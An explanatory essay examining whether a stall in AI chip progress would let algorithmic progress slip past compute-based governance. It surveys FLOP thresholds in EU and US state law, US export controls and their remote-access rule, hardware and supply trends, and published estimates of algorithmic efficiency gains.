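# If AI hardware progress stalls, does algorithmic progress escape governance?

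## Why governments regulate AI through computing power

Compute governance means steering the development of artificial intelligence (AI) by counting, limiting or monitoring specialised chips and the work that runs on them ("compute" is short for computing power). Governments adopted this approach in the early 2020s. The United States restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022, and the European Union and three US states have since passed laws that impose duties for AI models trained above a certain scale.

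Governments regulate AI through computing power because the most capable models have generally come from the largest training runs, and a large run needs thousands of chips, which outsiders can find and count. But developers also keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. The worry is that if chips stopped improving, developers would put their effort into these methods instead, and progress would continue through software, which rules about chips don't cover. This worry combines several claims that could be true or false separately.

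### Training, inference and FLOP

A modern AI model is a network with a very large number of numerical parameters, which are set during training. A language model trains on text split into tokens (words or fragments of words). The model predicts each next token, and a computer adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error, repeating this over trillions of tokens. Further training stages follow, such as fine-tuning on selected examples and reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer users, with its parameters fixed.

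The unit for all this work is the FLOP (floating-point operation), a single arithmetic step such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Training compute is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. It is easily confused with chip speed, which engineers give in FLOP per second. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one A100, a data-centre chip from the American company Nvidia, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at its rated speed of 312 trillion operations per second.

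A rule of thumb gives the training compute of a language model from two numbers that its developer always knows:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The 6 comes from counting operations. To make a prediction, the computer does roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter for each token, which makes 2. Working out how to adjust the parameters costs about twice as much again, which makes 4 more. (Some models use only part of their parameters on any given token, and then only the active ones count.) Take a model with 400 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens:

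6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

At their rated speed, 10,000 A100 chips would take about nineteen weeks to do this. In practice they would take considerably longer, because chips in a large cluster spend part of their time waiting for data from one another.

Inference needs only 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so a thousand-token answer from the same model uses about 8 × 10^14 FLOP. It would take about 45 billion such answers to match the compute used in the training run. Each answer uses very little compute, but a popular service can generate a great many of them.

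### Why chips make a convenient lever

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) made the first full case for governing AI through chips. Nineteen researchers from OpenAI, the Centre for the Governance of AI and several universities published it in February 2024. Tim Hwang had drawn attention to the idea in 2018. The paper argues that compute, one of the three technical inputs to AI alongside data and algorithms, is important enough to be worth governing and is the easiest of the three for governments to control.

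Governments infer that compute matters because of scaling laws, the finding that a model's prediction error falls smoothly, along a power law, as developers add compute, data and parameters. Developers have responded by using far more compute. The amount used to train notable models doubled roughly every six months from 2010, growing by a factor of about 350 million in thirteen years. Chips improved much more slowly, with the computation a dollar buys doubling only every two to two and a half years. Developers made up most of the difference by spending more and connecting more chips together.

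That governments can get hold of it follows, on their account, from four properties of the hardware.

Large clusters are hard to hide. One with 20,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding cooling. The buildings can cover several football fields and need permits and grid connections. Sastry and colleagues cite an estimate that only around 140 data centres above 100 megawatts existed in 2023.

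Chips are also exclusive. While one customer is using a chip's capacity, nobody else can, and whoever holds the chip can cut a user off. But once an algorithm is published, anyone can copy it for free. The paper cites the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm.

Computing power is also measurable. An inspector can count chips and multiply by their rated speed, but nobody has a comparable unit for the talent of a research team. The supply chain is narrow, too. A handful of firms dominate the design of advanced AI chips, their fabrication and the lithography machines that fabrication requires, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes the large majority of these chips.

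Sastry and colleagues acknowledge that regulating AI through computing power has limits. A satellite photograph can show a data centre but not which model is running inside. To find that out, governments have to ask the owner to report on customers, which intrudes on their privacy. Sastry and colleagues also worry about giving too much power to whoever controls the chips. They list algorithmic progress among the things that could make regulating computing power less effective.

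Three months later, Heim and Koessler made the narrower case for compute thresholds, meaning amounts of training compute above which a legal duty or ban applies. Developers can estimate training compute before a run begins, when there is no finished model to test, and cloud providers can check it without learning trade secrets. Because large amounts of compute are expensive, a threshold mostly spares small firms. Heim and Koessler recommend thresholds only as a first filter to pick out models that deserve a closer look. What the developer must then do would depend on tests of the model's actual capabilities.

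They also argue that a threshold is hard to evade, because a developer who cuts compute to stay below it will normally end up with a weaker model. They note that this holds for a given architecture and training algorithm. Better algorithms weaken the link between compute and capability, which they regard as gradual drift rather than evasion. They are responding to the computer scientist Sara Hooker, who warned in 2024 that thresholds might soon be obsolete. Much of the disagreement is about how quickly the link weakens and whether regulators can keep up.

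### Four ways to pull it

Reporting thresholds are the lightest way to regulate AI through computing power. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 required developers to tell the US government about any model that took more than 10^26 operations to train, and to share the results of its safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10^23 operations. No publicly known model had reached 10^26 when Sastry and colleagues wrote. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but state law still uses the 10^26 threshold.

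Export controls restrict access to the chips themselves. On 7 October 2022, the US barred the sale of the chips most relevant to AI to Chinese organisations and restricted the equipment used to make them. It updated the rules a year later. The rules do not cover consumer products such as gaming chips, although these are becoming powerful enough for some of the uses the rules were meant to block. Export controls do not depend on the size of any one training run. A developer short of chips has fewer for research trials and serving users, as well as for training.

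A third use is monitoring data centres. Executive Order 14110 also required owners of clusters capable of more than 10^20 operations per second to report the clusters' location and total capacity. At full capacity, such a cluster would perform 10^26 operations in under twelve days. The order covered foreign customers who rented that much computing from American cloud companies, too. Sastry and colleagues discuss going further, with an international registry of AI chips and technical methods for checking what a cluster is doing without exposing the customer's data.

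Caps are the most far-reaching option, and none has been adopted. One proposal would build limits into the connections between chips so that nobody could link enough of them for a very large run. Another would require several parties to agree before a risky run could start. The nineteen researchers disagree considerably about which of these mechanisms would be desirable at all. Critics of a related idea, licensing large amounts of compute, say it would entrench the biggest companies and invite them to capture their regulator.

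### The thresholds in law

As of December 2026 the EU and California have compute thresholds in force, and New York's and Illinois's take effect on 1 January 2027.

The EU sets the lowest threshold. Its AI Act imposes extra duties on general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which include any model with "high impact capabilities". Under the text of July 2026, as given in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*, regulators presume that a model has such capabilities once its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP. Its provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. A model also qualifies if technical tests show high-impact capabilities, or if the Commission designates it. Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when algorithmic improvements or more efficient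 hardware make that necessary. The EU's lawmakers therefore anticipated that a fixed threshold could become outdated, and the recital that the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces describes training compute as only "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

California's Senate Bill 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, sets a training threshold of 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. Under the statute, archived as AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), anyone who trains a model above this threshold is a "frontier developer". Frontier developers must publish a basic transparency report with each new model and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. "Large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have heavier duties, chiefly to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic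 risks. The legislature acknowledged in its findings that models made by smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risks too and need further legislation. From 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year.

New York's law, after an amendment, is nearly the same as California's. The governor signed the first version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and the amended one on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley. A&O Shearman's *New York enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* describes the first version as also covering models that a developer had made by distillation, which means training a smaller model on the outputs of a frontier one, if the compute for this cost more than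 $5 million. The definition in the amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no such clause. The amended law uses the same 10^26 threshold and revenue test as California's, but has a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents.

Illinois followed with the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini. The act has the same threshold and revenue test, and also requires a yearly audit by an independent third party.

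| Law | Training compute above | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 51 | 10^25 FLOP (a presumption) | In force |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 operations | Takes effect 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | 10^26 operations | Disclosure statements from 1 January 2027; safety frameworks and audits from 1 January 2028 |

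The choice of which computation to count matters as much as the threshold itself. Heim and Koessler had advised counting only pre-training, the main run on general text, because fine-tuning in the cases they knew of usually added about 1% and at most around 14%. But the three state laws also count fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, and the EU recital mentions fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data.

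None of the four laws bans training a large model. John Bailey, in AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), describes the state laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, in *Trust but Verify* (2026), see the purpose of California's law as gathering evidence for later policy. The immediate effect of a model falling below the threshold is therefore that the state learns less about it.

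### Algorithmic progress and effective compute

All of these thresholds are fixed numbers of operations, but the compute needed to reach a given capability falls over time as methods and data improve. This fall is called algorithmic progress.

Suppose that reaching some capability takes slightly more than 10^26 FLOP today, and that the requirement falls threefold each year (an illustrative rate). After one year, the same capability takes about 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP, which is below the threshold in the three state laws. After two years it takes 1.1 × 10^25, and a few weeks later it falls below the threshold for the EU's presumption as well. The developer doesn't have to evade the rules for this to happen, only to use current methods while the legal thresholds stay the same.

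The same change looks different from the side of a developer with a fixed budget. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a reference year:

effective compute = training compute × efficiency

If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a training run of 10^26 FLOP two years from now will produce a model that would take 9 × 10^26 FLOP to train today. That larger figure is the run's effective compute in today's terms. Heim and Koessler think effective compute would be a better proxy for risk than the raw count, but much harder to measure. A regulator would need to know how efficient each developer's methods are, and developers have good commercial reasons to keep that secret.

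A freeze in hardware would slow the growth of effective compute but might not stop it. Training compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. Combined with the illustrative tripling in efficiency, that makes effective compute grow twelvefold a year. If training compute stopped growing, effective compute would still grow threefold a year. But this calculation assumes that efficiency would keep tripling without additional compute, which the definition of effective compute does not guarantee.

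It is also unclear whether regulators should raise or lower a compute threshold over time. Heim and Koessler note that better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since less compute is needed for the same capability. Cheaper computation is a reason to raise it, because otherwise the duties would apply to ever smaller organisations. If chips stopped getting cheaper, much of the reason to raise the threshold would disappear, while any further improvement in algorithms would still be a reason to lower it.

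### The argument in four premises

A hardware stall, in the sense used from here on, is a marked slowing in chip performance per dollar or per watt. The argument that such a stall would take AI progress out of the reach of governance needs four premises:

1. Hardware could stall.
2. Algorithms would go on improving without growing compute.
3. Their gains would put dangerous capability below the scale of training that rules can see.
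4. Nothing else that regulators can observe could replace that scale.

If all four conditions hold, algorithmic progress continues after hardware stalls and escapes governance. Each condition needs its own evidence, so the following sections test them one at a time.

A stall in hardware progress means that chips stop improving. Compute could also grow more slowly while chips kept improving, if factories fell behind demand or governments agreed to limit how many chips anyone may own. The two situations have different consequences for a regulator, so they need separate names and treatment.

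Whether algorithms would keep improving during a hardware stall depends partly on where improvements come from. A shortage of new chips should hardly matter if researchers find improvements by thinking, but it would slow algorithmic progress if they have to run many trials, or if the best methods only help in very large training runs.

The third premise is specifically about dangerous capability. Showing that some useful models can be trained with less than 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP does not establish it, because many always have been. The premise also does not depend on a stall. Efficiency gains could bring the compute needed to train a dangerous model below a threshold during a hardware boom, which would be a real problem for thresholds but would have little to do with a stall.

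The last premise turns a problem for thresholds into a problem for governance. If the first three are true but regulators can still track something else, such as stocks of chips, the companies that own them, or what finished models can do, they would need to rewrite the rules but could still monitor the technology.

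## What it would mean for AI hardware to stall

The argument starts from a stall in chip progress, but the legal thresholds are based on training compute, which has grown for reasons besides better chips. How much a stall would slow developers depends on how much of that growth came from better chips.

### Where the growth in training compute comes from

The compute in a training run is a product of four quantities:

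training compute = number of chips × rated speed per chip × length of run × utilisation

Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that it reaches in practice. Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models and hardware, fitted trends to these quantities for leading models since 2018.

| Factor | Growth per year | Share of the growth |
|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69× | about 41% |
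| Length of run | 1.53× | about 33% |
| Speed per chip | 1.41× | about 27% |

Faster chips account for roughly a quarter of the growth. Because the factors multiply, each share is calculated from the factors' logarithms. Utilisation also rose, by about 1.1× a year, but Epoch AI had figures for only 22 models and left it out of the split.

Part of that quarter came from less precise arithmetic. A number stored in 8 bits (binary digits) is less precise than one stored in 16, but halving the bits roughly doubles the number of operations a chip can do per second. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports that common formats for AI have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, with little or no room to shrink further. Epoch AI also found that past formats took three to four years to spread widely. The state thresholds count operations regardless of precision, so a developer who switches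 from 16-bit to 8-bit arithmetic reaches 10^26 operations in about half the time on the same chips.

Buyers care more about performance per dollar and per watt than about the speed of one chip. Epoch AI calculates from chip sales that performance per dollar has risen by 49% a year since 2023, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. Its measure multiplies operations per second by bits per operation, so changing the number format alone does not raise it. Performance per watt improves by about 40% a year, doubling roughly every two years, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024).

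The length of runs will probably stop growing soon, whatever happens to chips. A developer who wants to release a model on a given date can start early and train for longer, or start late with better chips and methods. If chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate g, a run of length L achieves an amount of effective compute proportional to L × e^(−gL), which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and the computation a dollar buys by 1.35×. That gives

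L = 1 / (ln 3 + ln 1.35) ≈ 0.72 years, or 8.6 months

On current trends, frontier runs will reach this length around May 2027 (90% interval: August 2025 to September 2029). A chip stall would raise the limit, because nobody would gain by waiting for better hardware. Without the hardware term, L becomes 1 / ln 3 years, or about eleven months, a one-off increase of about a quarter.

### Three different events called a stall

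A hardware stall in the strict sense, or chip stall, is one of three events that could slow the growth of compute. In a supply slowdown, chips keep improving, but factories, memory makers or electricity grids can't supply or power as many as developers want. Under an access limit, good chips are plentiful, but a government stops some developers from using them.

Computation stops getting cheaper only in a chip stall. A supply slowdown may raise its price for a while, but the next generation of chips will still do more with the same electricity. Under an access limit, some developers can use the new chips and others can't.

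The events can also coincide. A data centre with a fixed power supply can still increase its computing capacity by about 40% a year if its owner keeps replacing old chips with more efficient ones. If chip efficiency also stopped improving, this growth would end.

### Why a chip stall alone would not freeze training compute

Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) estimates that frontier training compute has grown 5× a year since 2020 and training costs 3.5× a year. Both figures rest partly on outside estimates, since developers often keep the actual numbers secret. Dividing the first by the second implies that the amount of computation a dollar buys has grown about 1.4× a year. If chips stalled and spending kept to its trend, training compute would therefore still grow about 3.5× a year.

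Some of that spending pays for longer training runs, whose length has grown by about 1.4× a year since 2020. Once runs are as long as is economical, spending on training would have to grow through larger clusters alone, at about 2.5× a year.

| Situation | Growth of training compute per year | Time to grow tenfold |
|---|---|---|
| Current trends | 5× | 17 months |
| Chip stall | 3.5× | 22 months |
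| Chip stall, and runs at their maximum length | 2.5× | 30 months |
| The same, and spending flat | none | never |

Something close to the second row has already happened on a small scale. From 2023 to mid-2024, the average dollar bought only about 6% more performance each year, because most of the money went on Nvidia's H100 and its successor had not yet arrived in volume. Quarterly spending on AI chips still rose from about $3.8 billion at the start of 2023 to $27 billion in the second quarter of 2024, in 2025 dollars, according to Epoch AI's data. The computing capacity sold each quarter grew roughly sixfold during 2023. This shows that demand for compute can grow very quickly while chips barely improve, although an eighteen-month gap between generations is a weak test of a permanent stall, and the industry was starting from a low base in 2023.

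The harder constraint is money. AI companies are still increasing their spending at about the rate the calculation assumes. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that Anthropic's spending on compute grows fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI also reports that OpenAI's president testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, triple the figure for 2025. But spending on chips across the whole industry has been growing only about 1.7× a year, which is the 2.5× annual growth in the total capacity of chips sold each quarter divided by the 1.49× that comes from better value. A training run whose cost rises 3.5× a year takes an ever larger share of that spending, which can't go on indefinitely.

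The companies that build most data centres are also running short of their own cash. In June 2026 Epoch AI's *AI data centers* projected that capital spending by Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle would overtake their operating cash flow in the third quarter of that year. After that they would have to borrow or draw on savings to keep expanding. If chips stopped improving, every increase in training compute would have to come from more spending or longer runs, so the companies would reach a limit on spending sooner. For training compute to stop growing, spending would therefore have to stall as well as chip progress.

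### Chips are still improving

AI chips were still improving in late 2026. Nvidia's GB300, which accounted for the largest share of AI chip spending at the end of 2025, delivers about 2.3 times the performance per dollar of an H100. According to Epoch AI, Nvidia has begun shipping the next generation, Rubin. Google's TPUs are improving too. Broadcom, which supplies them, shipped about 65% more of them in the third quarter of 2026 than in the second, while the total computing capacity of those shipments doubled.

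Soon after OpenAI released GPT-4, Brian, a contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that the methods behind progress in machine learning had mostly stagnated or would do so within ten years. He argued that the big hardware gains came from one-time steps, such as moving from general-purpose processors to specialised ones and rewriting low-level instructions by hand. The ten years are not up, and the gains from changing number formats fit his pattern well. But chip designers have so far found new gains as old ones ran out, and the growth in performance per dollar since 2023 does not depend on the change of formats. A regulator would be preparing for a slowdown that is possible but does not yet show in the sales data.

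### Memory, packaging and power

Limits on supply are easier to find. The computing capacity sold each quarter grew sixfold in 2023 and has grown 2.5-fold a year since. Epoch AI sees some signs of a further slowdown, but they are not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull between chip generations.

The International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that studies energy markets, expects data centres of all kinds to double their electricity use to 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2030 under governments' stated policies. Its *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 lists delays in grid connections and shortages of chip packaging, memory and power equipment as limits on growth, as Asianet Newsable reported in *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030*. Packaging joins a processor to its memory in one unit. Three companies make nearly all of the memory in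 short supply, a fast type called high-bandwidth memory. Earlier in 2026, the IEA expected this shortage to last at least until the end of 2027.

Power equipment takes longer still. *The IEA Weighs in*, from the newsletter *Current Climate*, gives the agency's lead times as one to two years for high-end memory, two to three for transformers and five for gas turbines. Manufacturers are wary of building many new factories for a boom that might pass. Developers have tried to bypass the grid by generating their own electricity, but only 5.6 of the 70 gigawatts of on-site capacity they have proposed are under construction.

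Data centres' electricity demand grew by almost 20% in 2025, but the IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) keeps its central outlook for 2030 close to the one from a year earlier, because shortages in energy and technology supply chains are holding back construction. AI companies have therefore grown more slowly than they would like, but there is no sign of a standstill. A gigawatt-scale data centre takes about two years to build, so much of the capacity for 2027 and 2028 is already on order or under construction.

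### The US rule on remote access

An access limit already exists for Chinese companies. The US export controls of 2022 restricted chip shipments to China, but a Chinese company could still rent the same chips in a data centre elsewhere. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which administers the controls, issued a rule to stop companies from getting round them this way (BIS, 2026).

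The rule took effect on 19 November. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence to supply advanced chips anywhere in the world if it knows that a data centre will use them to provide "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo, or to companies whose ultimate parent is headquartered there. The rule adds up the capacity of data centres that share resources as a single system, so operators can't avoid the limit by spreading a customer's work across them. It also covers chips that an operator bought for another purpose and later switched to Chinese customers.

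"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure, which Epoch AI uses to assess value for money, is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 16,000, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. At their full 16-bit speed, these would take about five months to perform 10^25 operations and more than four years to perform 10^26. The rule therefore applies to much smaller clusters than the training thresholds in the EU and the US states are meant to cover.

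Data centres that already served such customers have 90 days to obtain a licence. Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the US sees a high risk of diversion. Companies based in the US are exempt if they file monthly reports, as are the recommendation systems of online shops and social media (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*).

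Within a week, *B300 rental prices fall as Asia’s data centres look for US buyers* (Stan, 2026) reported that rents for Nvidia's B300 were falling and that Asian operators were looking for American customers for their capacity. Black-market prices, however, had risen. Earlier that month, when Nvidia was already restricting how much its partners could rent to Chinese customers, *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) had put the price of a rack of smuggled B300s at $2.8 million. Unlike a chip stall, an access limit creates a price gap across a border, and smugglers profit from it.

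It is also much easier to reverse. In January 2026 the same agency had loosened its controls, replacing a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips such as Nvidia's H200, as Baker McKenzie reports. Chinese developers are the closest thing to a real test of AI research under limited compute, but chips keep improving for everyone else.

### How a chip stall would affect oversight

A chip stall would make some of a regulator's work harder, mainly because old chips would keep their value. Currently, the median time between the release of a leading chip and the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years, according to Epoch AI. At current rates, new chips offer nearly five times as much computation per dollar and almost four times as much per watt after four years, so a cluster hidden for that long falls far behind new ones. In a stall, the hidden cluster would remain as good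 as a new one until its parts wore out.

Such stocks exist in China. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought in between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000, or about a third of the country's AI compute. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, December 2026) puts the restricted Nvidia chips that had ended up in China at more than 1.5 gigawatts. That is enough to power about 1.2 million H100s, which is within Epoch AI's range. Nobody has gathered these chips in one place, but a cluster with a hundredth of the median estimate, running at full speed, would perform 10^26 operations in about six months.

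Existing chips are also the hardest for governments to track. In *The Closing Window*, a study of how states could lose the ability to restrain AI, Barnett (2026) argues that following new chips out of a few factories is considerably easier than finding those already sold. Smuggled chips lack the sales and financial records that investigators would normally use. Rapid growth in computing capacity makes this less of a problem over time. Suppose governments began registering every new chip today and owners retired none of the old ones. If the world's computing capacity kept growing 2.5× a year, the unregistered chips would make up only about 6% of it after three years. In a chip stall, with spending on chips still growing 1.7× a year, they would make up about 20%.

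Trailing manufacturers would also gain, because the leading chips would no longer be improving. The Chinese company Huawei made about 6% of AI chips in 2025. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia has only 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If several countries learned to make chips as good as Nvidia's, regulators would lose the narrow supply chain that makes new chips easy to count. Catching up would take time, because only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced lithography machines, and the US and its allies restrict their export. Barnett points out that new ways of making semiconductors have historically taken decades to mature.

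However, a stall would keep large training runs physically large. Performing 10^26 operations in 100 days at 40% utilisation takes about 29,000 H100s. These chips cost around $760 million at 2025 prices and would draw about 36 megawatts before cooling, based on Sastry and colleagues' figures for an H100 cluster. If chips keep improving at current rates for four years, the same run will need about $155 million worth of chips and less than 10 megawatts, which is far easier to overlook. In a stall, it would still need 36 megawatts and a grid connection to supply it.

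Larger runs would also become more conspicuous. Epoch AI found that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months, while its *AI energy use* reports that the record for power capacity has doubled every ten. More efficient chips would explain a gap of about that size. Without efficiency gains, doubling a site's computing capacity would require doubling its power supply.

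So a chip stall would make it easier for governments to spot new training runs of a given size, but harder to find old chips. Which effect matters more depends on how many operations it takes to train a dangerous model. If it takes 10^26, the developer needs tens of thousands of chips in one place or closely linked, and a stall makes those harder to hide. If better algorithms let a few hundred old chips do the training, the stocks of old chips that a stall preserves become the larger problem.

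## How fast AI algorithms are improving

Whether a few hundred old chips could train a dangerous model depends on how quickly the compute needed to train one is falling. Published estimates range from about twofold to about sixtyfold a year. Some of this spread comes from limited data, but much of it comes from researchers using the same term for different quantities.

### How researchers estimate a rate

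The simplest estimate compares just two models. Suppose one developer uses 8 × 10^24 FLOP to train a model that scores 70% on some test, and a year later another developer reaches 70% with 2 × 10^24. The compute needed for that score has fallen fourfold in a year.

Such neat pairs are rare. New models are usually both larger and better designed than old ones, and they score higher, so researchers have to work out how much of the improvement came from size. A common assumption is that capability C rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute F:

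C = k ln F + b

Here k reflects how much capability a developer gains by adding compute without changing methods, and b is the quality of the methods. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed to reach last year's capability falls by a factor of e^(Δb/k).

Most of the difficulty is in estimating k. Compute and methods have improved together for more than a decade, so rising scores fit a large k with slow algorithmic progress about as well as a small k with fast progress. To tell these apart, researchers need models of different sizes built with the same methods and data, but few developers publish such families along with their training compute.

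Researchers also have to choose a measure of capability. They have long used pretraining loss, which is how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later training stages. It falls smoothly as models grow, but it doesn't capture the gains from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, do capture those gains, but models master them within years or even months, and developers can tune a model to do well on them.

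### Frontier and catch-up progress

Two models from the Chinese company Alibaba show how fast a capability can get cheaper once somebody has reached it. Qwen3-30B-A3B came out in spring 2025, about seven and a half months after Qwen2.5-72B. It took roughly a tenth of the training compute and was the more capable of the two. A tenfold fall in seven and a half months is equivalent to about fortyfold in a year. (The newer model is less of a bargain than this suggests, because it writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers and so costs more to run.)

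This is catch-up progress, the fall in compute needed to match an existing capability. Frontier progress is the gain that better algorithms give the most capable models at the largest scale, and it need not be close to fortyfold. Measuring it directly would require running the methods of 2024 at a far larger scale than anyone attempted that year. That would be expensive and would produce an obsolete model, so researchers extrapolate from smaller runs instead.

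Catching up is likely to be faster because a follower knows that the capability is achievable and may know roughly how the leader achieved it. The follower can also train on data generated by the leader's model.

### Estimates from pretraining

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. This is a 2.8× efficiency gain per year, or somewhere between 1.8× and 5.3×. Many forecasts use a similar threefold yearly rate, including Epoch AI's calculation of the best length for a training run. The paper's estimate comes from fitting scaling laws, with extra terms for algorithmic improvement, to more than 200 evaluations of language models from 2012 to 2023 on two standard bodies of text, Wikitext and Penn Treebank.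 Over the same period, growth in compute contributed even more to performance than better algorithms did.

The estimate is best treated as a description of past progress. Its data end in 2023, before developers began training models to reason at length, and it covers only pretraining. The data are also noisy, as the paper acknowledges.

In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) ran an experiment instead of analysing old results. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose a representative public recipe for building a model and a public collection of training text. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to 10^19 FLOP, and tested them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the six years, better data cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. The two gains were largely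 independent. If they multiply, the total is about 44×, or 1.9× a year.

This is the lowest of the estimates, and it probably understates progress at the frontier. The experiment used only public methods, and its largest runs were a millionth the size of the EU's threshold. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) reports that measured gains differ greatly with the size of the run. Patel and Han themselves suggest that the main value of new model designs may have been to make very large runs possible, which small runs can't show. They also think careful data selection may matter less for large models, which can absorb more mediocre text without harm.

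### Estimates from benchmarks

Loss data miss the later stages of training, where developers have made many of their recent gains. Benchmarks cover those stages, but no single benchmark stays useful for long enough to show a trend. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by placing 179 models and 38 benchmarks on one scale. Each model m has a capability C_m, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D_b and a slope α_b. The expected score is

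score = σ(α_b (C_m − D_b))

where σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Because the models took overlapping sets of benchmarks, the fit can compare two models that never took the same one. On the resulting scale, GPT-4 from March 2023 stands at 1.60, GPT-4.5 at 2.09 and GPT-5 at 2.65. The best models gained about 0.55 units a year.

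The next step was to find k. The researchers used three families of Llama models from Meta, each of which comes in several sizes built with the same methods, and got an average k of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by

e^(0.297/0.168) ≈ 6

or about sixfold a year. The range of plausible values is enormous, from no improvement at all to fiftyfold, mostly because of k. The first two Llama families imply rates of 5× and 4×. The third, Llama 3.1, has a much lower k and implies 20×. Ho and colleagues are suspicious of that family but found no strong reason to exclude it. If they follow the models with the best methods at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rises to 9×.

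So much of the result depends on twelve Llama models. The formula also counts only training compute, although some recent models, including GPT-5, do better partly because they compute for longer when they answer. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't*, GPT-4.5 very likely took more training compute than GPT-5, yet GPT-5 scores 0.56 units higher on the scale. With k at 0.168, OpenAI would have needed 28 times as much compute to get that gain from scale alone, and it got there within about six months. Epoch AI attributes the gain to new techniques in the later stages of training. Those techniques count as algorithmic progress, but part of the 28-fold gain comes from the extra compute GPT-5 uses each time it reasons through a question.

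### Estimates of catch-up progress

Researchers can measure catch-up progress without k by picking a capability level, listing the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier model, and fitting a line through them. Ho and colleagues tried this in an appendix and got rates between 2× and 400× a year, with a median of about 10×. They had little data and thought the method unreliable.

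The same method gives higher figures when applied to a larger set of models, released between March 2023 and September 2025. The compute numbers are Epoch AI's estimates, and the capability measure is the testing company Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks. The median rate across capability levels is 16× a year. An average that gives more weight to levels where many models set records is 57× a year. At these rates, the compute needed for a given capability would halve every two to three months.

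A few inefficient models may produce this result. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B and xAI's Grok 3 are widely thought to have needed a great deal of compute because their methods were comparatively inefficient. If a model like that is the first to reach some level of capability, the next developer to reach it with ordinary methods appears to have made a huge advance. Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, by Epoch AI's estimates, but algorithms almost certainly didn't improve that much in a week. If such models do explain the result, it would be better to report separate rates for catching up with Llama or Grok and for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini.

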